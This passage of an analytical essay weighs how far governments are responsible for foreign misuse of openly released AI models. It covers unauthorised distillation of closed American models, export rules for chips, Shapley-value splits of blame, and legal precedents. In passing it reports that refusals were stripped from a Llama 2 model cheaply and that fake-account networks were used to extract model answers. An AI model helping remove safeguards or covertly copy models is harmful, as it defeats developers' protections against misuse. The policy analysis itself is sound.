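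The agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not mean that the government ordered the campaigns. But if the agencies are right, Beijing cannot claim not to have known where some of its companies' abilities came from.

### Chips and rented computing

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could use advanced American chips by renting time in data centres in other countries. Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive for Kimi K3 (KIberblick, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand to get round export controls (Park, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

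The Commerce Department moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Companies now need an export licence to supply American chips to a data centre outside the United States if the centre gives companies from China, or from other countries under American arms embargoes, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

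The limit is low for training a leading model. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, though they could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months.

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and that the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. It also reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing abroad (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). That would move Kimi K4 to around the middle of 2027.

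All of this comes from unnamed insiders. The chip rule is unlikely to explain why Z.ai missed a target in the month the rule took effect, and one insider partly blamed American companies' better protection against distillation. Z.ai also has its own data centre with Chinese chips. Moonshot is more exposed because it rents computing abroad. Constantin (2026) adds in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe. Moonshot had also reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy.

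If the reports are right, Washington can delay the models that Chinese companies are able to build and release openly, even though it cannot change what Beijing allows them to publish. This delay also has external effects. A free Kimi K4 would arrive later both for a clinic in Nairobi and for anyone hoping to use it to attack a bank.

### Counting the same harm twice

Suppose a developer in country A publishes a base model, a developer in country B publishes an adaptation of it, and criminals do 24 units of harm that they could not have done without both. Either country could have prevented all of the harm by keeping its model private. Blaming each country for all the harm it could have prevented therefore assigns 48 units of blame for 24 units of harm. If the two countries had instead published interchangeable models, the same method would assign no blame to either, because criminals could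 have used one model if the other had been withheld.

The Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order of joining, gives a total that matches the harm.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 24 |
| B, then A | 24 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 12 | 12 |

The split is equal only because neither model is useful to the criminals without the other. If they could have done 6 units of harm with the base model alone, A's share would be 15, the average of 6 and 24, and B's would be the remaining 9.

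An equal split also leaves out what the parties knew and wanted. Developer A may have published a general-purpose model with no particular misuse in mind, and developer B may then have trained it on stolen bank records to make it better at fraud. Each country still gets 12 units, because the split is based only on causation.

It also ignores how easily B could have replaced the base model. Country C might have published one just as good. If C counts as a third party, the Shapley value then gives B 16 units and A and C 4 each. C then has a share of a crime in which nobody used its model, which seems unfair. An analyst can instead take C's model as given. B's share is then 24 and A's is zero, because B could have done the same without A.

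Adding necessary parties shrinks everyone's share. Counting the criminals as a third party leaves each with 8 units, and counting the chip supplier as a fourth leaves each with 6. A government that wants to look blameless therefore has a reason to list as many foreign inputs as it can.

### An American model adapted in China

Although R1-Distill-Llama-70B was built on American weights, the Shapley value assigns nearly all of the 24 units to China rather than splitting them evenly with the United States, because China could have supplied both the base and the adaptation. DeepSeek released six distilled models together, four of them built on the Chinese model Qwen. In its own tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama version, so fraudsters in Brazil would have lost little if Meta had never published Llama.

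In early 2023, Alibaba had not yet published any Qwen weights, and a Chinese developer who wanted a good base model had few alternatives to Llama. The American share would therefore have been closer to 12.

### A closed model copied without consent

Now suppose that a Chinese developer distils a closed American model without permission and publishes the result. Criminals use it to do 1 unit of harm a month for 24 months. Without the American model's answers, the developer would have taken six months longer to build an equally good model, and criminals would have done 18 units of harm by the same date. The Shapley value is 21 units for China and 3 for the United States. The six-month figure is invented, but the reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that losing access to American inputs can set a Chinese developer back by months.

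Three units of the harm still depend on the American company's work, even though it did not consent. But most of the responsibility for them should fall on the developer who took the answers, because the company had kept its weights private and forbidden this use, and its government had not permitted any release.

The same reasoning applies earlier in the chain of development. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). If people whose work a developer takes without permission still bore a full share of responsibility for the consequences, those authors would be partly to blame for whatever criminals do with Claude, which hardly anyone would accept.

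How much responsibility shifts depends on how the developer got the material and how well the owner protected it. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole confidential files, and in October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies and funds connected to him (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). A developer who distils a model receives answers that the provider chose to sell, so paying for them honestly but breaking the provider's terms is closer to a breach of contract than to Ding's theft. Using stolen cards or login details is fraud, and Anthropic says the networks of fake accounts did this.

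A provider that knew of such a campaign and did nothing would keep part of the responsibility. Anthropic knew by February, yet between May and July Alibaba alone allegedly collected about nine times as many exchanges as the three companies accused in February had. Anthropic did close accounts and strengthen its defences, and the reported slowdown in China suggests that such defences have some effect. The American government also knew of the problem, but its export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov pointed out in June in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026).

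A breach of an open-weight licence excuses the first developer much less. The Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT broke Meta's rules, but Meta had put the weights where anyone could download them and could have expected some users to ignore its terms.

Whether a country consented to the copying also affects how much credit it deserves for the benefits. If students in Kenya learn to program with Kimi K3, and K3 gained some of its skill by copying Claude, then Anthropic's work helped them. But the United States deserves little credit for generosity, because its government and Anthropic both tried to prevent the copying.

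## When a government is responsible for what foreigners do with a model

The Shapley value measures how much a loss depended on a country's release, not whether the country's government did anything wrong. Fraudsters who use a Chinese model to rob a bank chose to rob it, and the Chinese government can fairly ask why it should answer for them. Even if losses abroad count in full, a government has several possible defenses against blame for a particular loss, some much better than others.

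### The case for blame

The case against a releasing state has four premises:

1. The state could have prevented the release.
2. Its officials could foresee serious harm abroad.
3. The release contributed to the harm that followed.
4. The state did not take reasonable care to prevent that harm.

If all four are true, the state deserves some of the blame, though perhaps much less than the person who did the harm. A careless state whose release contributed nothing to the harm still acted badly, but it isn't to blame for that harm. A state that took every reasonable precaution isn't to blame either, even if its release did contribute.

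Governments can reply that they had no power to stop the release. In 2000 an American appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and nobody knows whether judges would extend that protection to model weights. A government may also be unable to stop a release if the developer moves abroad or someone steals the weights.

A gap in a country's own law is a weak defence against claims by other countries. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which sank or captured more than 60 Northern merchant ships for the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), the arbitrators objected that a neutral country must amend its laws if they are too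 weak. Britain had to pay $15.5 million.

Foreseeability is a low bar for responsibility, because anyone can foresee some misuse of any useful tool, including kitchen knives and email. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) nevertheless argues that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for its use in war, even if they did not want that use, because they could reasonably foresee it. In its view, they may clear themselves by taking steps to make that use less likely.

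A government seems to deserve blame for a model's misuse only if its officials could have foreseen the kind of harm and roughly how bad it could be. They need not have been able to foresee who the victim would be, but a vague expectation that someone would misuse the model seems too little. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, judges risk by what a properly informed observer would have known. Officials who never asked for a test therefore cannot plead ignorance of what it would have shown.

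Governments can use the replacement argument to dispute the claim that the release contributed to the harm. If an equally good foreign model really was available, the release added little, and the state has little harm to answer for. Governments can also argue that the criminal, not the release, caused the harm.

Reasonable care is hard to define for a model that can't be recalled once it is released. Kapoor and colleagues objected in 2024 to making developers responsible for downstream use, because open developers have little ability to monitor or prohibit it. A duty to supervise every user would amount to a ban on open weights. But a government can take care before release by requiring tests on a copy of the model retrained not to refuse requests, making the developer filter out dangerous training material, delaying the release while others fix their software, or warning foreign governments.

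The American judge Learned Hand suggested a rule for such choices in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Care requires a precaution if

B < Δp × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, Δp the amount by which it lowers the chance of an accident, and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a month of testing costs 20 million dollars and lowers the chance of a 5-billion-dollar attack by one percentage point. The expected saving is 50 million, so a careful government would insist on the tests. If a ban would lower the chance by ten points but cost users 2 billion, the expected saving of 500 million would not justify it.

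Applying Hand's rule requires a probability of harm, and nobody has a reliable one for the worst outcomes. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to act against the risk of human extinction from AI without waiting for scientific certainty. They note that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precautionary regulation, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability is unknown. Because their argument is about extinction, it gives little guidance on lesser harms such as bank fraud.

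### When a criminal acts in between

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended the common view that a later wrongdoer can cut off an earlier person's responsibility. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to go out when a second man, acting on his own, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that only the second man caused the forest fire, because a free, deliberate and informed act intended to bring about the harm breaks the causal chain.

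On this view the fraudster poured the petrol. The developer only dropped the cigarette, and the government only failed to forbid smoking.

The principle does not cover accidents. If a clinic gives a patient the wrong dose because a model made a mistake, nobody chose the harm, so no deliberate act breaks the chain of causation between the release and the injury. The principle also does not protect people who had a duty to guard against the very act that occurred. In 1948 an English court held a decorator liable for the theft of a client's jewellery because he had left her front door unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper. The thief acted freely, but the decorator was supposed to lock the door precisely to prevent theft.

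So the criminal's free choice relieves a government of responsibility only if the government had no duty to guard against such crimes. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a similar test in international law. A court first asks whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, then whether the connection is direct, foreseeable and significant enough to justify responsibility. A release could meet the first condition but not the second, in which case the state would not be responsible.

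The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes nearly the opposite view to Hart and Honoré. As *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) explains it, his theory of distributed moral responsibility starts by holding everyone who contributed to an outcome fully responsible, whatever they intended, and then allows exceptions. That starting point is too broad for open weights because it would hold even the chipmaker and the electricity company fully responsible. The paper raises the practical question of whether toolmakers can foresee and prevent the consequences. If they cannot, the theory has to rely mainly on its exceptions to determine who is responsible.

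Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a middle position that suits governments better. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrongdoing. A getaway driver who helped plan a robbery goes beyond complicity and counts as one of the robbers. Someone who merely approves of the robbery afterwards is not complicit, because they contributed nothing to it.

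According to notes on their 2013 book, *On Complicity and Compromise*, blame for complicity depends on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the helper is for the act that helped;
- how much that act contributed;
- how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

A government that lets a developer publish a model usually does not want anyone to be robbed. This lowers its blame but does not remove it, since Lepora and Goodin think that knowingly contributing is enough for blame. Contributions also differ in how close they are to the crime and whether the helper can reverse them. An open release is several steps away from any particular crime, but it is irreversible, so a government that discovers its mistake cannot stop contributing.

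### Strangers and known wrongdoers

A locksmith who opens a house for a known burglar is complicit in the burglary. A locksmith who publishes a book on lock-picking probably is not, even though some readers will be burglars. The first locksmith knew which crime was coming and could have refused that customer and still served others, while the author could not tell which readers were burglars.

An open release resembles the book in both respects. Beijing does not know who will download the next Kimi model, and it cannot let a hospital have the file while keeping it from a gang. That makes a government much less complicit in any one crime than a supplier who knows the customer. But the number of readers matters. Suppose one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack, and 5 million people obtain it. The chance that at least one of them will do so is

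1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 99.3%

Each attacker freely chooses to commit a crime with the model, but officials can be almost certain that someone will, even if they don't know who. This knowledge doesn't make them accomplices, but it gives them ample reason to take precautions.

A government's ignorance of who uses a model is also partly its own choice. It could have required developers to keep the most dangerous models on their own servers, where they could check their customers. A state that lets a company publish the weights gives up that check, usually for reasons unrelated to crime. Although it can fairly say that it did not know the attacker, it cannot treat its lack of control as an accident.

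The case for holding a government responsible is stronger when it knows of a particular planned misuse. The American minister in London had warned the British government about the *Alabama* before it sailed, so Britain knew what the ship was for. If Chinese intelligence learned that a ransomware gang was waiting for a model and officials let the release go ahead unchanged, China would be much closer to supplying a known wrongdoer. Responsibility is even clearer when a state helps a gang install or improve a model after publication, because the state has chosen whom to help.

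### What international law requires

No treaty deals specifically with harm from published weights, so an injured country would have to argue from older rules. The oldest comes from a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, that damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington with its sulphur fumes. A private company owned the smelter, but in 1941 the arbitrators held Canada responsible. They ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that injures another country by fumes. The injury must be serious and established by clear and convincing evidence.

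The word "permit" would suit a complaint about release policy, but the evidence would be much harder to supply because few investigators can show which model an attacker used and what it added to the attack. Weights also differ from fumes that drift across a border by themselves, because they have no effect until someone runs them.

Britain's claim against Albania in the *Corfu Channel* case is a closer precedent. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other countries' rights. The case shows that a state can be responsible for a danger someone else created. But Albania's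 mines lay in a known place, whereas a state that releases a model does not hold, and cannot find, the copy that a hacker uses in a third country.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. The articles cover both a large chance of significant harm and a small chance of disaster. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state that takes due care to prevent foreseeable harm abroad is not at fault if harm happens anyway.

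These articles apply only to harm through an activity's physical consequences. Without that limit, they would support a claim over open weights quite well. In the commentary's example of a weapons store, an accidental explosion is a physical consequence of storing explosives, but an attack with the weapons is not, because storing them does not mean that anyone will use them in war. A hacker's use of published weights looks more like the attack. The articles are also not a treaty, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them as of July 2015. In *Duties Owed*, Walton proposed extending liability for transboundary harm to minor cyber attacks, but the proposal concerned attacks sponsored by states.

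Under Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is also responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and would itself have broken the law by committing it. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which helps war victims seek reparation, the official commentary adds that the helper must intend the act to happen and contribute significantly to it, though its help need not be essential.

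Lawyers disagree about the degree of knowledge or intent that Article 16 requires. Moynihan (2016), in a paper for the London institute Chatham House, calls the issue difficult. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) proposes a lower standard, under which it would be enough that the helper should have known.

Article 16 would be hard to apply to an ordinary model release, such as that of Qwen, which Russian hackers used against Ukrainian officials. Even if the hackers worked for Russia and the attack was unlawful, China would be responsible only if it had known about the plan, or perhaps ought to have known. There is no public sign that it did. Article 16 also concerns aid to another state, and most people who misuse models do not work for one. Just Security argues that a state also faces a high legal risk if it assists an armed group's violations, but its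 argument concerns groups that the state deliberately supports.

### The 2025 climate opinion

The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is more useful to a country complaining about a model release. The Court said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to protect the climate, including by licensing oil and gas exploration or subsidising fossil fuels. Because the wrongful act is the state's own lack of care rather than the emissions, a state can be responsible even though private companies do most of the emitting. Its duty of due diligence includes regulating them.

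A government that leaves publication to Meta or Moonshot therefore cannot use the popular defence that the company's conduct is not its concern, if it had a duty to regulate that conduct. The Court also says that due care requires a state to make and enforce rules, seek out scientific information about the risk, assess dangerous projects beforehand, and sometimes notify and consult other countries. States must take more care when the possible harm is more likely or more serious, and when they have greater means. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) also lists control over the source of the risk as a factor. By those standards, China and the United States owe more care over model releases than Switzerland does.

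Under the opinion, a state may also have to act when many countries together create the danger and nobody can identify that state's share. If two governments release equally capable models, neither could escape its duty of care by blaming the other. A state can breach this duty without causing any damage, but a country seeking compensation must also show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss.

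Oil licences are a fairly good comparison in one respect, because foreign buyers often burn the oil a country produces. But burning oil always releases carbon dioxide, whereas nearly all uses of a model are harmless. The Court could also rely on decades of climate science to call the risk indisputable. Researchers have no comparable evidence for open weights, because they have good measurements of what models can do but hardly any of the harm they cause.

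It is also unclear whether the duty extends beyond the environment. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including members from the United States and China, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts committed by computer. The climate opinion is not binding, and neither China nor the United States accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so a country harmed by one of their releases might never get a hearing. No court has yet ruled on whether a government's policy on releasing model weights is lawful.

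### Arms exports and published research

Arms export rules are an appealing precedent for release policy, because governments already accept some responsibility for what foreign buyers do with weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers tanks, missiles, rifles and similar weapons, but not AI models. A state must refuse an export if it knows that the weapons would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, it must assess the risk that the weapons could help someone commit terrorism, organised crime, or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains after any safeguards. China joined the treaty in 2020, while the United States signed it but never ratified it.

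The knowledge test would stop hardly any open releases, since officials seldom know of a planned atrocity. The risk test looks more promising because officials must assess the risk in advance and can consider precautions, but it depends on having a particular buyer to assess. Officials can examine an army's record, demand a promise not to resell, and stop supplying spare parts if the army breaks it. An open release goes to the best and worst recipients at once. Some recipient could always commit such a crime, so the outcome would depend on how officials understood the word "overriding". Weapons are also made for violence, while a hospital may need a model that finds software flaws to repair its own systems.

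Published research is a contrasting case, since few people would blame the Dutch government if a terrorist learned something from a Dutch biologist's paper. Publication lets other scientists check the work and prepare defences, and readers usually need years of training before they can do anything dangerous with it.

Even so, governments have sometimes intervened. In 2011 a team led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam reported making a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the full paper to the journal *Science*, and granted it in April 2012. The government took some responsibility for a decision that governments normally leave to scientists and editors.

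Using a model's weights takes less skill than using a research paper. Someone who reads about a new attack on browsers still has to write the program, whereas someone who downloads a strong model can ask it to write one. Defenders can also read a paper to understand its result, but they have to test a model to learn what it can do, because nobody can tell from reading the weights. The comparison between releasing a model and publishing research therefore fits DeepSeek's published training method better than it fits the weights of R1.

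### Who else is to blame

The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* criticises the debate on open weights for treating the decision to release as the only one that matters. It proposes making developers responsible for training and release, companies that build products with the model responsible for how they deploy it, and users responsible for deliberate misuse. The same principle can also apply to states and download sites.

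| Party | What it controls | When it is most to blame |
|---|---|---|
| User | The harmful act | The harm was deliberate |
| Developer | Training, testing and publication | It published in spite of alarming tests |
| Releasing state | The rules for publication | It knew of the danger and required no precautions |
| Host platform | The download page and any service running the model | It kept helping after learning of the misuse |
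| User's own state | Police, courts and local networks | It employed or sheltered the attackers |

Blaming one party more for a harm does not require blaming another less, even though shares of causation must add up to 100%. If a guard sleeps while a robber robs the bank, neither one's fault reduces the other's. The International Court of Justice takes a similar approach to states. An injured country may pursue each state that broke its own duty, though the compensation may have to be divided among them.

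If the attribution is right, Russia was both the user and the user's own state in the attack on Ukrainian officials, and it bears nearly all the blame. Hugging Face was the only other party that could have blocked the hackers' access, but only if it had recognised their requests. China's fault, if any, was very small, since the model probably added little to the attack.

Responsibility is ordered differently when the harm is accidental. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a South-East Asian company whose medical chatbot, built on Llama, gives patients false information. The company is the obvious party to sue. Tran calls the foreign developer's responsibility legally unsettled. The company chose to use a general model for medicine and could have tested it on medical questions, so the American government would bear far less responsibility than the company.

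Developers often escape legal consequences even when they deserve some blame. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) concluded that if a terrorist started a pandemic with help from a retrained model, the EU's draft AI law of the time would probably place liability on the unknown person who retrained and republished the model, not on the original developer. It found this unreasonable once retraining had become easy. Druzin and colleagues add that international human rights law binds states but imposes no direct legal duties on companies. If a developer's own government does not regulate it, a victim abroad may have nobody to pursue except an anonymous criminal.

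The user's own state is often best placed to act after a model is released. If fraudsters in São Paulo use a Chinese model, Brazil can arrest them and China cannot. That is a reason to blame Brazil if it protects them, but it does not excuse Chinese officials for carelessness before the release, when they had their only chance to act.

### Llama in 2023 and 2024

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. The US government could hardly have prevented that leak under its existing rules. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies, then gave up as the model spread and some recipients contested the requests, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Meta deliberately published Llama 2 in July 2023. The Commerce Department could have tried to narrow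 the exclusion for published software before then, though a court might have stopped it.

Some misuse was easy to foresee. In June 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak of its LLaMA model, mentioning fraud, malware and harassment. That October Palisade Research reported that it had removed the refusals from a Llama 2 model for less than 200 dollars. But nobody had good evidence that these models could help someone cause a catastrophe.

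Llama had few open rivals in early 2023, so the argument that foreign users could have turned to another model was weak, but Llama could have contributed to little serious harm then. By the time Reuters reported on the Chinese military researchers in November 2024, they were using an old model for an experiment. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* found that no developer was known to have sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, even after clear misuse, a failure that in Llama's case was Meta's more than the US government's.

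The American government took some care. In July 2023 it obtained voluntary promises of safety testing from Meta and six other companies, and in October President Biden ordered a study of open weights, which the Commerce Department published in July 2024. Its advice to keep collecting evidence was reasonable for models of that strength. The government could have started earlier, but it deserves little blame for Llama given what it knew then. The same policy would be harder to defend for a much stronger model.

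### A frontier-level release in 2026

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was a more capable model, so the case for holding China responsible is stronger. China had no registration rule when Zhipu published it, but officials had discussed keeping the most capable models in the country, and in April they had blocked the sale of Manus. They almost certainly could have stopped Zhipu, and the lack of a domestic rule has been a weak defence since the *Alabama* arbitration.

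The danger was also foreseeable, given officials' worries about GLM-5.2 and the British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July. A properly informed observer would have expected GLM-5.3 to be even more capable and known that users could remove its refusals.

The weakest part of the case is contribution, because nobody has shown publicly that GLM-5.3 made any of the South Korean break-ins possible. On the evidence so far, Beijing may have been careless over GLM-5.3 without being responsible for those losses. There is no public record of officials testing the model before release or warning other governments about it. If they did neither, they fell short of the standard in the climate opinion, assuming that standard applies to weights at all.

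The registration duty was in force by the time Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. The model was good at hacking even after Moonshot's filtering. If the company registered it as the rule required, Beijing could no longer say it lacked the power or the information to act. Yet the registration form has no field for safety test results. Requiring those results and sharing the serious ones with other governments before release would be a very small burden on Beijing.

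## Weighing credit for benefits against blame for harms

The release of GLM-5.3 gave a strong free model both to programmers abroad and to anyone planning to break into a bank's computers. If Beijing was careless in allowing the release, it can still claim some credit for helping the programmers.

Credit can mean three things here. An analyst can count the programmers' gains when judging what the release did for the world. People can praise the Chinese government for those gains. The government can also ask to owe less to the people the release harmed, which lawyers call set-off. The case for counting the gains is strong, the case for praise is weaker, and there is hardly any case for set-off.

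### Why benefits abroad should count

A critic who blames Beijing for harm that Chinese models do in Seoul assumes that the welfare of people in Seoul matters, so the benefits those people get from Chinese models must matter too. Counting only foreign losses would mean condemning almost every useful technology, including antibiotics and the telephone.

The usual arguments for reducing a government's blame for harms also reduce its credit for benefits. If similar models are available elsewhere, a release adds less harm and less benefit. If a fraud committed with a released model is mainly the fraudster's responsibility because he freely chose to commit it, then the good work a nurse freely chooses to do with the model is mainly to her credit, not the government's.

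Duties are less symmetrical, since states must take some care not to harm people abroad, but few people think they owe foreigners a free language model. A government that publishes no models therefore wrongs nobody, though it may do less good for the world than one that allows many releases and is occasionally careless.

### Benefits sought for profit or influence

China profits from many of the benefits it brings to other countries. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Logan (2025) described its exports of clean-energy equipment as largely commercial, with companies seeking markets abroad partly because they could produce more than they could sell at home. A family in Pakistan gets as much electricity from a solar panel sold for profit as from one donated by a charity, so the seller's motive is no reason to leave the family's gain out of the total. Likewise, Alibaba gives away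 Qwen to attract cloud customers, but that is no reason to leave out the gains of the people who use it.

Motives matter more for praise than for blame, as the philosopher Joshua Knobe found in an experiment. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), he asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. In one version of the story, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he cares only about profit, not the environment, and starts the programme. The other version is the same except that the programme will help the environment.

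Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had caused it intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped intentionally. A second experiment, about a lieutenant who did not care whether his soldiers lived, gave similar results. Across the two experiments, people assigned an average of 4.8 points of blame out of 6 for harm, but only 1.4 points of praise for help.

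Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler report in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that researchers have since found the same pattern with other stories and in other languages. Some philosophers suspect that people call the harm intentional only because the question gives them no other way to condemn the chairman. To check this, Sytsma and colleagues asked 67 people to rank four statements, two of which blamed him. About 52% chose as their top statement that he was to blame and had acted intentionally, and 21% chose that he was to blame but had not acted intentionally. People therefore seem to believe that the harm was intentional, although they could still be wrong.

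Zardai thinks people have a good reason to blame the chairman for the harm without praising him for the benefit. On this view, people deserve blame for what they do either intentionally or voluntarily, but deserve praise only for what they do both intentionally and voluntarily. In both stories, the chairman started the programme voluntarily but did not aim to affect the environment. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe also denies that the asymmetry is a distortion, arguing that moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily make sense of one another.

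The asymmetry is reasonable because the chairman is equally indifferent in both stories, and indifference is a fault in someone about to do harm but no merit in someone about to do good. The asymmetry becomes a bias only when people let it affect how they add up the benefits and harms, since a cleaner river is worth just as much when the person who cleaned it didn't care.

Beijing gains influence only if foreign users find the models useful, so it wants those users to benefit, at least as a means to that influence. It therefore deserves more praise than the chairman, who helps by accident. Perhaps it deserves about as much as a baker who makes good bread to sell. It would deserve more if it also supported users who could offer it nothing in return, such as speakers of a language with no commercial market.

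### Why benefits rarely cancel harms

Suppose clinics in Nairobi gain 100 from a release and customers of a Korean bank lose 40. The world is 60 better off, but none of the clinics' gain reaches the customers. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The winners don't have to pay, so a release can pass this test even if a customer who lost her savings gets nothing.

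Risks are easier to accept when they are mutual. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that drivers may expose one another to the ordinary dangers of traffic, but someone who imposes a one-sided risk, such as a pilot flying over houses, should pay for the damage. South Korea uses open models and is also attacked by people who use them, so its risk is partly mutual. If a country has banks that attackers can rob but hardly any chips to run the models, it bears much more of the risk than of the benefit.

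Benefits can still justify a decision that harms someone. A regulator may approve a vaccine that protects millions of people, knowing that it will seriously injure a few. That protection is a good reason to approve the vaccine, but it doesn't cancel the claims of the injured. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines through a fund that Congress created in 1986. The vaccine's benefits also don't excuse a manufacturer who skips a cheap purity test, because the vaccine would have protected just as many people with the test.

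As with a manufacturer's product, the benefits of a government's model release can justify only those risks that nobody could have avoided without giving up the benefits.

### Who answers for a tonne of carbon

Climate negotiators have argued for decades about how to credit and blame countries for effects that cross borders and depend on other people's choices. Several accounting rules have come out of that argument.

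Production accounting, which the Kyoto Protocol used, assigns emissions to the country that releases them. Consumption accounting starts from the same figure, adds the emissions from making a country's imports and subtracts those from making its exports. According to *Fairness in Emissions Accounting* (Düvel and García-Portela, 2026), this lowers China's figure from 8 tonnes a person to 7.2. Extraction accounting assigns emissions to the country that took the fuel out of the ground. Norway exports most of its oil, so its figure would be far higher. The Stockholm Environment Institute presents this rule as a way to correct climate policy's focus on fuel users, and Green and Kuch (2021) argue that states should answer for their fossil fuel reserves, production or infrastructure.

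Kander, Jiborn and colleagues (2015), in *National greenhouse-gas accounting for effective climate policy on international trade*, start from an explicit principle of symmetry, that accounts should credit whatever lowers global emissions and penalise whatever raises them. Production accounting fails this test because a country can improve its figure by moving a steelworks abroad, even if the new one pollutes more. Consumption accounting fails because it assigns all emissions from export factories to the buying countries, so a country that cleans up those factories gets no credit.

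Their solution is to subtract exports at the world average:

account = emissions at home + emissions from making imports − exports × world average emissions per unit

Suppose a country emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide to make a tonne of steel for export, and the world average is 2 tonnes. It adds 1 to its account for the emissions at home and subtracts 2 for the export, so its account falls by 1. If it emitted 3 tonnes instead, its account would rise by 1. The rule assumes that an average producer would otherwise have made the steel, so it roughly measures marginal contribution. Kander and colleagues admit that usually nobody knows which supplier would have stepped in, and that the method suits small changes better than large ones by big exporters.

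### Credit for emissions avoided abroad

Exported solar panels are harder to account for because most of their effect on emissions comes after the sale. Myllyvirta (2025), in *China's clean-energy exports in 2024 alone will cut overseas CO2 by 1%*, estimates that making the solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and wind turbines that China exported in 2024 released 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In use, these products will avoid about 220 million tonnes a year abroad, and 4 billion over their lifetimes. Production accounting attributes the 110 million tonnes to China and the savings to the importing countries.

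Although it looks unfair to China, leaving the savings out of its account keeps two countries from reporting the same reduction, so the national figures still add up to what is in the atmosphere. The size of the saving also depends on what the equipment replaces. Myllyvirta notes that an electric car currently saves nothing in Uzbekistan or Botswana because electricity generation there is so carbon-intensive.

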